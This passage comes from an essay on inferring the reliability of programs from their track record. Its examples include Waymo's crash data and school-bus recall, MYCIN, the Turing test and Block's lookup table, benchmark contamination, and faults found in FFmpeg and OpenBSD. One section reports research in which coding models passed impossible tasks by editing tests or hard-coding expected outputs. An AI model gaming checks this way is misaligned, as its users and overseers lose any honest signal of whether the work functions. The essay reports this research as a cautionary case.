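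Waymo's record is now about that long. In September, Waymo (2026) published figures covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The figures compare the number of crashes the cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers | Crashes fewer than expected |
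|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% fewer | 841 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% fewer | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% fewer | 56 |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% fewer | 36 |

The top row implies about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Luck cannot plausibly explain a gap that large.

This almost matches the mileage in the 2016 target but does not quite meet the target, which concerned deaths alone. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* says that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately. Waymo's mileage also does not refute Kalra and Paddock, because their calculation was about testing before release. Waymo collected most of its miles by carrying passengers, with a fleet that has grown to about 4,000 cars,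 so the public shared the risk while Waymo gathered the evidence.

Drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for injuries of any kind in its comparison, though not the rate for serious ones. It also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo chose these methods itself, but an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result. The institute's researchers examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicate records and scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, which left 64 crashes.

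According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had, and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is almost exactly Waymo's own figure. In Austin the cars crashed 4% more often than people, but they had driven relatively little there. Even this study relied on Waymo for the mileage. No rule requires companies to disclose their mileage, and the others don't, so nobody outside those companies can calculate how often their cars crash.

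Critics quoted by Infobae object that the comparison is between new cars with expensive sensors and all the cars on the road, including old ones with distracted drivers. Much of the improvement might then come from automatic emergency braking. This matters less to someone deciding whether to get into the car than to someone judging the driving software. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that total figures can understate unusual cases and minor incidents.

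### The school buses

American drivers have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to let children on or off. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason. In Austin, where school buses carry cameras to catch drivers who pass them, the school district found 19 cases involving Waymo cars. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing the street.

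Waymo's engineers had also noticed that such events were becoming more frequent, and in October they traced the cause, which the company explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). For some time the software had included a feature to keep the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and the feature had caused no known trouble of this kind. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on.

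Waymo's crash statistics could not have revealed this, because none of these cars hit anyone. In a record that counts only crashes, improperly passing a school bus is a success if nobody gets hurt. Waymo's safety chief told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that its cars encountered thousands of school buses every week, so the failures were also a small fraction of the total. Miles driven before the August release could not have been evidence about a fault that first appeared after it.

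The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, none of which went to a workshop. Waymo had installed new software on all of them by 17 November, more than three weeks before it filed the recall in December. The update gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of the way. A company can correct the same fault in thousands of self-driving cars within two weeks, which is an advantage over human drivers, but all of those cars can also acquire a fault at about the same time.

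The violations continued after the fix. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the district had counted 24 by January 2026, four of them since the recall. At least one had a different immediate cause, which NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes. On 12 January an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle in its direction to stop for a bus. The software then prompted a human assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. This is a small real example of a person making a computer's driving worse, as Moor had imagined.

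Waymo says its cars behave better around school buses than people do, and the Austin district issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds in the period when Waymo received its 24. An assistant chief of the district's police replied that about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. His comparison is a little unfair, because a fleet on the road all day meets far more buses than one driver does. But the 7,000 violations don't establish Waymo's claim either. Settling the matter would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each met.

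In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had been adequate, because most of the violations under review had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, but schools were on holiday for part of that time.

That same month, California stopped Waymo's driverless trips on freeways after cars repeatedly entered closed areas. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that one drove into a construction zone on 5 November. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so even a 271-million-mile record is little help in judging how the cars handle a closed freeway lane.

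The record is enough to conclude that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people on city streets than human drivers do, because the standard is clear, the numbers are large and companies have to report injuries. But the same program could still have a dangerous fault around school buses. A passenger may reasonably rely on the overall figure, but a school district needs a separate record of encounters with buses, and a new one after each update that might affect how the cars behave around them.

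### Medicine without explanations

Doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand how lithium steadies people with bipolar disorder. The philosopher Alex John London drew on this history in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, verifying that something works can matter more than explaining why. He wanted regulators to approve a diagnostic program for a specific task after careful testing, and not to give up accuracy to get a program that people can understand.

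Plausible explanations have misled doctors. After a heart attack, irregular heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. In a trial published in 1989, 7.7% of patients who took two of these drugs died over an average of about ten months, compared with 3.0% of those who took a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, and only a count of the deaths showed that the reasoning was wrong.

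In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued for thorough validation, including tests on patients from other hospitals, over tools meant to explain a neural network's decision about a single patient. One such tool colours the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the result. The colours show only where the influential pixels are. If they fall on the diseased part of the lung, a doctor will naturally assume that the network recognised the disease, though it may have responded to something else in the same place. Ghassemi and her colleagues saw explanation tools as mainly useful to developers looking for faults.

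One objection to both papers is that validation may not carry over from one hospital to the next. An aspirin tablet is the same everywhere, but a program's inputs depend on local equipment and on which tests the staff order and when. Many American hospitals used the software company Epic's program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) checked the program on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, it scored 0.63. It missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, despite raising alerts in 18% of stays. London could fairly say that careful validation exposed the problem. But it did so after the program was in wide use, and another hospital would have to repeat the work to know how the program performs there.

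The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raised a different objection in 2019. She agreed that explanations added afterwards are unreliable, but argued that developers should instead build models simple enough for people to read, and that these are often as accurate, or nearly as accurate, as more complex ones. Reading such a model once helped researchers recognise that a high-scoring program for pneumonia patients was unsafe.

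Suppose also that a doctor knows an opaque program is right nine times in ten, but thinks it is wrong about her current patient. She can't tell from its record whether this is one of its errors. A good reason for the program's answer might help her tell, if the program could supply one, though by Ghassemi's argument a bad explanation could easily make her decision worse.

### Reliability without transparency

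The philosopher Juan Durán has tried to specify when people may trust a program they cannot follow. He set out his view with Nico Formanek in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) and applied it to medicine with Karin Jongsma in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). His view builds on reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. For example, most people can't explain how their eyes work, but they are justified in believing what they see in good light.

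Durán calls his version computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a program's result if the program is reliable, and four kinds of evidence indicate that it is:

- Verification and validation, which check that the code computes what its designers intended and that its results match the world.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether the results hold up when someone varies the inputs or assumptions.
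- A history of successes and failures with the program or the methods behind it.
- The knowledge of the experts who build and assess it.

This requires much more than a clean record. Verification usually involves reading code, so Durán relies less purely on performance than Moor does. But Durán denies that anyone has to trace how the program arrived at a particular result.

The main objection is the generality problem, an old objection to reliabilism in general. Every result can be described as coming from many different processes, and some may be more reliable than others. A program might identify skin cancer correctly in 95% of all photographs but in only 70% of those of dark skin. When it examines a patient with dark skin, the result can be described as coming from a process that is right 95% of the time or from one that is right 70% of the time. The patient should care about the 70%,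 but only someone who thought to divide the results by skin colour would know that figure. The school buses were a similar case, a poor record within a very good one.

It is also unclear how to weigh the four indicators against each other, for instance when the experts are confident but the program has hardly any history. Durán and Jongsma add that even when a result is trustworthy, what the doctor should do also depends on what the patient wants.

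### MYCIN and its judges

All these arguments assume that someone can eventually tell whether the program was right. That is often in doubt when choosing antibiotics, because doctors may have to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the bacteria, and experts disagree about the best drugs. MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics, was Moor's example of a program working under fuzzy standards. Moor reported that in a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

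That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same experts would have accepted a colleague's advice, though unacceptable advice to one patient in four does sound dangerous.

Victor Yu and colleagues answered that question in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, also published in 1979. They took ten cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each. One came from MYCIN, five came from specialists on the Stanford faculty, three came from less senior people, including a medical student, and one was the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight meningitis experts from outside Stanford then judged the prescriptions without knowing that any of them came from a computer.

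Eight judges assessed prescriptions for ten cases and rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time. The five faculty specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN also covered every treatable infection. Although 65% is lower than 75%, it is much better evidence of competence because it can be compared with other prescribers' scores. It does not show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist, because the gap between them was two of the 80 ratings each received.

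Moor had expected assessors to depend more on a program's justifications as standards became fuzzier, but these judges saw only prescriptions. Yu and his colleagues included prescriptions written by people and hid the source of each one, which turned the judges' opinions into a record that anyone could count. The method still depends on the judges. MYCIN's rules came from specialists in the same field, so if those specialists and the judges had all been wrong about a drug, the program would have repeated the mistake and the judges would have accepted it.

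## Could a program behave perfectly and still lack the ability?

The experts who judged MYCIN's prescriptions did not know that a computer had written any of them. Alan Turing had proposed a similar test for conversation in 1950, now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and suggested asking instead whether a machine could do well in this test.

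Many readers have taken Turing to define thinking as the ability to pass his test. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask whether a machine that passes really thinks.

### Passing as evidence of thinking

Moor instead treated the test as a source of inductive evidence, in *An analysis of the turing test* (1976) and again in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001). If a machine passes a rigorous test, we have good reason to infer that it thinks, but we may have to withdraw that conclusion later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes his example, in which a machine passes and we then learn that a person was running it by remote control.

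This inference has the same form as Moor's 1979 inference from good performance to competence, but its conclusion is stronger, because thinking is supposed to explain the performance. In 1978 the philosopher Douglas Stalker argued that the performance is better explained by the machine merely following a computational procedure. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, summarises Moor as replying that intelligence explains the performance just as well, if not better.

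A single conversation is weak evidence, since a poor machine may be lucky or meet a gullible judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Moor for writing as if a machine either passes or fails on one occasion. Enough long conversations with skilled judges can make a lucky pass as unlikely as we like. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Moor reported in 2001 that this had not happened. But in a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges talked for five minutes to a person and to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the experimenters had told to adopt a persona. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time.

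Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, objects that Moor misunderstood Turing's purpose. In 1948 Turing had called intelligence an "emotional concept", meaning that whether we see it in something depends partly on our own state of mind. If so, a machine's intelligence is not a fact about its inner processes that the test could provide evidence for. She may be right about Turing, but people can still use his test as Moor recommended.

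### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block presented the best-known argument that behaviour can never guarantee intelligence. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. He used "psychologism" for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of internal information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every situation they might ever meet, and yet one could be intelligent and the other not.

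Block first tried to strengthen his opponents' definition of intelligence. If intelligence is defined as passing the test, the judges can't be wrong, but judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning the user's sentences into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judges from the definition and assumed, for the sake of argument, that we could define a "sensible" reply.

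Block also replaced actual behaviour with a capacity, because an intelligent person may be paralysed or may pretend to be stupid. He then defined intelligence, or more precisely conversational intelligence, as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

He then described a machine that has this capacity:

1. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is finite, because people can type only so many characters in an hour.
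2. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might give whatever answers Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. The judge types a remark. The machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that remark, picks one, and types out its second sentence.
4. The judge types another remark. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one, and types out its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up.

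The machine replies sensibly to anything the judge types, so it meets the definition. But it only searches a list, and Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and wrote it down. Block concluded that no capacity for behaviour is sufficient for intelligence, and that psychologism is true.

Block's argument excludes only certain kinds of processing, such as looking up every reply. It does not count against every computer merely because people write all programs. Block held that programmers could give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, and its intelligence would then be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own even though her parents did much to produce it. He also accepted that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from people's.

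### The size of the table

Block discussed the obvious difficulty that the list would be enormous. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations.

Storing the conversations as a tree saves a lot of space because the tree needs only one reply to each remark, so it branches only when the judge types something. With 10¹⁵ possible remarks at each turn, the tree grows as follows.

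| Remarks by the judge | Replies to store |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 10³⁰ |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ |
| 8 | 10¹²⁰ |
| 50 | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

At 100 bytes each, the replies to a single remark would take up 100,000 terabytes, which a large data centre could hold. The replies needed for six remarks would outnumber the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, let the judge type longer remarks, of up to 500 characters each, mostly using the 10,000 most common words. He estimated that this gives about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than any particle, so even the replies to the first remark would not fit in it.

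Multiplying his figures for 50 exchanges gives about 10¹⁸³⁷⁶ entries. His draft gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 10²²²⁷⁸ from the version published in 2014. These differences don't matter in practice.

### Why an impossible machine might matter

Block said his machine needed only to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition, and a single imaginable counterexample is enough to refute one. If someone defined life in a way that made paper clips alive, we could reject the definition without having a better one.

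This reply fails against Moor, who was not offering a definition. We often accept inductive conclusions despite imaginable alternatives. A doctor who sees a typical measles rash diagnoses measles, although it is logically possible that someone painted the spots on. She would need to take that possibility seriously only if people actually did it. Similarly, a machine that nobody could build gives us no reason to doubt a machine that has passed a demanding test. Turing made much the same point in a 1952 broadcast. Proudfoot reports that his remarks suggest that storage limits rule out a lookup machine, and that even if people could build one, it would take years to answer a question.

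Block left open the possibility that the machine could physically exist. He suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, so that any amount of information could fit into a space the size of a head. Shieber answers that current physics rules this out. According to the holographic principle, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides.

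Block's other suggestion was to make the machine smaller. The judge could use Basic English, which has only 850 words, and the machine could combine a modest table with tricks like ELIZA's. The machine would not have to be perfect, since people also misread questions, get bored and ramble. Block admitted that such tricks would only postpone the rapid growth in size, but thought they might postpone it long enough for the machine to imitate a human conversation.

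McDermott thinks the argument goes wrong here. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that." A pure table needs a separate set of branches for every name the judge might have given. A programmer can merge these branches by storing the name and inserting it when asked, but the machine then remembers something instead of looking up a finished reply. McDermott argues that nobody has proposed a way to shrink the table significantly without solving the hard problems of how people use language and keep track of a topic. Once the program was small enough to fit in a real computer, it might no longer be obviously unintelligent.

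Block also argued that amending the definition to require the machine to avoid an explosion in size would add a condition about how the machine works inside, which is what psychologism requires. This seems right as a point about definitions, but it leaves open whether an outside observer could tell that a machine satisfies the condition.

### Shieber's bound

Shieber argues that a judge can find this out if the machine's storage is limited, though he accepts that Block is logically right. He borrows from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which one party convinces another of something by answering a series of random questions.

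For example, suppose Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines have different structures, and Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly picks one at random, redraws it with the dots scrambled, and asks him which one it was. If the networks really differ, he can work out the answer. If they have the same structure, he can only guess, with a one in two chance of being right. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

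Shieber applies similar reasoning to conversation. He makes these assumptions:

- The judge picks sequences of remarks at random from all the possible sequences, each with the same chance and independently of the others.
- The judge can tell whether the replies to each sequence are sensible.
- A machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences, including those that nobody ever tries.
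- The machine passes if it replies sensibly to more than three quarters of the sequences in the test.

A machine without the general capacity could still pass if the judge happened to pick sequences it could handle. For a test of k sequences, the probability is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about one in 500 for 100 sequences and one in 10²⁷ for 1,000. For 300, the formula gives about one in 140 million, although Shieber prints one in 10¹⁰.

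This shows that the machine can handle a large share of the possible sequences, but not how it does so. To rule out a lookup table, Shieber calculates the most storage any machine could have. He assumes that storing one bit takes at least a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, and finds that the accessible universe has room for at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits. He rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe.

The number of possible sequences doubles with each extra bit of information in the judge's remarks, so it reaches 10²⁰⁰ after about 670 bits. English carries about one bit per character, or five per word. The critical length is therefore about 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say.

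Suppose the judge's remarks in one conversation come to 160 words, or about 800 bits. That allows about 10²⁴¹ possible sequences of remarks. Even a table that filled the universe could hold replies to fewer than one in 10⁴⁰ of them, so a judge who chose a sequence at random would almost certainly pick one not in the table.

The result hardly depends on how much information the universe can hold. The holographic principle implies a limit of 10¹²⁰ bits, which lowers the critical length to about 80 words. If the limit were 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the critical length would rise to about 800 words, or four minutes of speech. The table branches only on the judge's words, so a real conversation might need to last twice as long, which is still short.

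The assumption about random choice is harder to satisfy. Human judges don't choose evenly from everything someone could say in English. They say hello, ask about the weather and try the same few trick questions. A table of replies to popular remarks could do quite well with such judges, though it would fail as soon as one of them said something unusual. The same problem arises when testers give a program a different mix of demands from the one it gets in use.

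Shieber's argument also rules out only lookup tables. He says that it does not prove that a machine that passes is intelligent, because someone may find another unintelligent way to pass. But it does answer Block's example as an objection to a careful judge's inference that a machine that passes is intelligent.

### Could the table itself be intelligent?

McDermott questions Block's claim, which nearly everyone grants, that the table would obviously not think. He imagines that cognitive scientists have written a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind and is as intelligent as she is. The program will run for one hour and could receive only a finite number of different remarks in that time, so a compiler (a program that rewrites other programs) could work out in advance what the model would say to each.

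Compilers routinely make small changes of this kind, replacing a calculation with its result when the result can be worked out in advance. A compiler that did this everywhere would eventually reduce the model to a huge list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, print that", which is Block's table. None of the changes affects what the program does. McDermott sees no plausible point along the way at which it would stop being intelligent, so he thinks we can't simply assume that the table isn't intelligent.

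Earlier in the same paper, McDermott does not allow a team of actors to write the table by imagining Aunt Bertha's replies, because the judge would then really be communicating with the actors through a recording. A similar objection may apply to the compiler. To fill in the replies, it has to work out how the model would react to every possible remark, which looks very much like running the model. If the model thinks when it runs, it may have done all the thinking before the judge arrived, and the table may be a recording of that thinking. Block could then be right about the table even though McDermott is right that the compiler never changes the program's behaviour.

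### Thinking and going on performing

Whether a machine thinks is a different question from whether it will keep performing well. Moor's 1979 argument was about performance, and Block's machine is not a counterexample to it. Its table contains a sensible reply to everything the judge could type for an hour. Someone who saw the machine do well for ten minutes and inferred that it would do as well for the next fifty would be right, whether or not it thinks. By Moor's definition, the machine is competent at hour-long conversations.

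Sounding like a person does not make a program correct, either. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, separates whether language models have passed a Turing test from whether they passed in the right way and whether they are intelligent. He argues that passing is irrelevant to the problems that arise when people take a model's answers at face value. Someone who wants advice on antibiotics needs to know how often the advice is right, and they can't learn that from a judge's opinion of whether it came from a human.

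How a system works can still affect how well it performs later. Block tells the story of a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, playing black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's move on the second board, copies the second's reply on the first board, and so on. He plays brilliantly in both games but knows only how to pass moves along. (The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that the story was true.) Anyone who judged Jones by those games would expect him to play well against a single opponent the next day, but he would lose badly.

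Jones's method works only under the conditions in which he built up his record. Nobody can build Block's complete table, but incomplete tables are common, and they have the same weakness as Jones's method. They give perfect answers to the questions they contain and may fail on all the others.

### Programs that pass only the tests

Suppose a programmer has to write a program that counts the days between two dates, and she can see the ten tests it has to pass. She could hard-code the answers by writing ten lines, each of which checks for one test's pair of dates and prints the expected result. The program would pass every test but be useless for any other pair of dates. Someone who read the code or tried an eleventh pair would notice this within seconds.

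Language models that write code sometimes do something similar. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini altered the tests for existing programming tasks so that a program could pass only by violating the instructions. In one version, based on repairs to real software, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the tested inputs and returned the expected outputs. When the researchers hid the tests, the cheating almost disappeared. But hiding tests also removes information that, on ordinary tasks, can help a programmer find honest mistakes.

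### Questions seen in training

A language model can also store answers without anyone intending it. Researchers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are on the internet, and companies train models on text from the internet, so a model may have been trained on the questions and answers before the test, which researchers call contamination.

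*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, looks for contamination, meaning benchmark material in the models' training data. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported bugs in public software, and most of the fixes are available online. A model reads the bug report and tries to fix the bug, and it succeeds if the fix passes a set of tests. OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the correct fix for each task and up to 15 turns to find out how much of that fix the other model could recall. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix, or details of the task description word for word, for some of the tasks.

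OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently. It found serious problems with the tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct repairs. One task required an option named exactly "edit_only", a name the description did not mention. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had added an option with that name. A skilled programmer who had never seen the software could have written a correct repair and failed, while a model could pass partly because it had memorized the answer. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

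Shieber's analysis helps explain why publishing a benchmark does this damage. His bound holds only if the judge picks questions that the machine could not have prepared for. An outsider who sees a transcript of a successful test can't tell whether the judge did this, because the machine's makers may have known it could handle those questions. Shieber compares this to a rigged demonstration, which can impress an audience but not the people who arranged it. With a public benchmark, even the people running the test may not know which answers the model has already seen.

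A model that has seen a question before might have been able to answer it anyway. To find out, testers need new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Rapaport recalls Turing's remark that examiners use spoken examinations to discover whether a student really understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In a spoken examination, the examiner can always ask a question that the student has not prepared for.

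In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested whether memory explained models' scores on a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. They had people write more than 1,200 new problems to match the old ones in style and difficulty, and kept them private. Some models' accuracy was as much as 8% lower on the new problems, and the models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems tended to show larger drops. The strongest models did about equally well on both sets. Those models could do the arithmetic, as their public scores had suggested, but the private problems were needed to rule out memory as the explanation.

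## How can a program that works well contain a fault?

A model that solves problems it has never seen is probably not relying on memory, but it may still contain faults that none of those problems trigger. The same is true of programs that people write line by line, and the reason is easier to see there. Butler and Finelli point out that software doesn't wear out or break as hardware does, and that its faults are there from the beginning. If a program fails for the first time after ten years without an update, the fault has usually been there the whole time.

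### From fault to failure

A fault causes a failure only if three things happen in order:

1. The program runs the faulty code.
2. The code puts the program into a wrong state, for instance by storing a wrong number.
3. The wrong state affects the output.

The program that treats every fourth year as a leap year can run its faulty rule and still give correct answers. The library runs the rule for every loan, but the rule is right for all years from 1901 to 2099, so the program stores the right number of days. For a lease from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2126, it stores 36,160 days instead of 36,159. If it then converts the days to whole weeks, the user still gets the correct answer, 5,165.

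A wrong state can also stay in memory and affect a later output. The program may then fail on an ordinary input, and anyone who looks only at inputs and outputs will have trouble finding the earlier input that caused the failure.

Testers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. But running a faulty line is only the first step toward exposing the fault, since the line can run millions of times without ever storing a wrong value.

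### Why nearby cases are a poor guide

An engineer who has seen a beam hold ten tonnes can be confident that it will hold nine, because the beam responds smoothly to its load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that nobody can rely on this continuity in software. A program can be right for every number up to 65,534 and wrong for 65,535. Software failures usually come from particular combinations of events that are hard to foresee, rather than from a stress that a tester could gradually increase.

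Programmers often make mistakes at boundaries, such as the largest number a program accepts, so testers check those values. This works well when the specification mentions the boundary. But some boundaries exist only because of how a programmer chose to store a number, and a tester who has not seen the code has no particular reason to try them.

### The FFmpeg and OpenBSD faults

FFmpeg is a free software library that many browsers, phones and streaming services use to decode video. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a fault that Anthropic's language model found in FFmpeg's code for H.264, a common video format.

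H.264 divides each frame of a video into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a block, it sometimes needs pixels from the neighboring block, but only if both belong to the same slice. To check this, it keeps a table with the slice number for each position in the frame. Each entry has 16 bits, so it can hold any number from 0 to 65,535. FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535 to mark "no slice here yet". The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits, and FFmpeg sets no limit on it.

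Real videos have only a few slices per frame, so the counter never gets near the marker. Even if a full HD video put every block into its own slice, a frame would have only 8,160 slices. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices. Their numbers start at 0, so the last slice is number 65,535, the same as the marker. When FFmpeg processes a block of that slice at the edge of the frame, it looks up the position beyond the edge, finds 65,535 and treats the missing neighbour as part of the same slice. It then writes data outside the memory reserved for the frame and crashes.

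According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Much of FFmpeg's testing is fuzzing, in which testers feed a program millions of randomly generated files and watch for crashes. Apparently, none of the tests ran the line with the one slice number that would have produced a wrong state.

If those five million runs had been a random sample of the videos people watch, the 3/n bound would put the failure rate below about one in 1.7 million. The true rate may well be that low, and ordinary viewers probably never noticed the fault. But an attacker can build a file that triggers the fault and send it as often as he likes, so a low failure rate in ordinary use gives little protection. In this case the danger was limited, because the fault lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place,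 and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to use it for anything worse than a crash.

FFmpeg's programmers chose the marker in 2003, when they added support for H.264. That choice became a security flaw only in 2010, when they reorganised the code. Every human reviewer missed the flaw for the next 16 years, too.

The same model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw depended on two mistakes. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of each range but not the start, and this omission was normally harmless. The other mistake could crash the machine, but only if the start of a range was both below one number and above a higher one.

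No genuine report could satisfy both conditions. But OpenBSD compared the numbers by subtracting them in 32-bit arithmetic, which gives a result with the wrong sign if they are more than about two billion apart. Since OpenBSD didn't check the start, an attacker could send a start far enough away to satisfy both conditions and crash the machine remotely. A reviewer who looked at the second mistake alone could reasonably have decided that no input would reach it.

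### How common are rare faults?

These examples do not show how common such faults are. Edward Adams published some of the best-known evidence on this in IBM's research journal in 1984. Thomas still recommended the paper in *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020), when a colleague asked for research linking the number of defects in a program to how often it fails.

Littlewood and Strigini, using Adams's data on large systems, report that the rarest third of faults cause about one failure each in 5,000 years. A customer who uses such a system for ten years has about a one in 500 chance of encountering any one of these faults. But if the system contains 1,000 of them, the customer can expect one to show about every five years. If 5,000 customers run the system, each fault will show somewhere about once a year. The manufacturer can therefore know about many failures that almost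 none of its customers have experienced.

The conditions that turn a fault into a failure can also change as a product ages. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, studied these conditions, which they called triggers, in a large operating system and found that the mix changed over the two years after its release. Good performance in the first year is therefore weaker evidence about the second than it would be if customers kept using the product in the same way.

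### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Adams's data came from failures customers had experienced. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) instead ran programs on far more inputs than an ordinary acceptance test would use.

Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities work separately to write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile to intercept an incoming object. They accepted a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests, with a new set for each program.

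Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. If such events came every ten minutes, a million of them would cover about twenty years of use.

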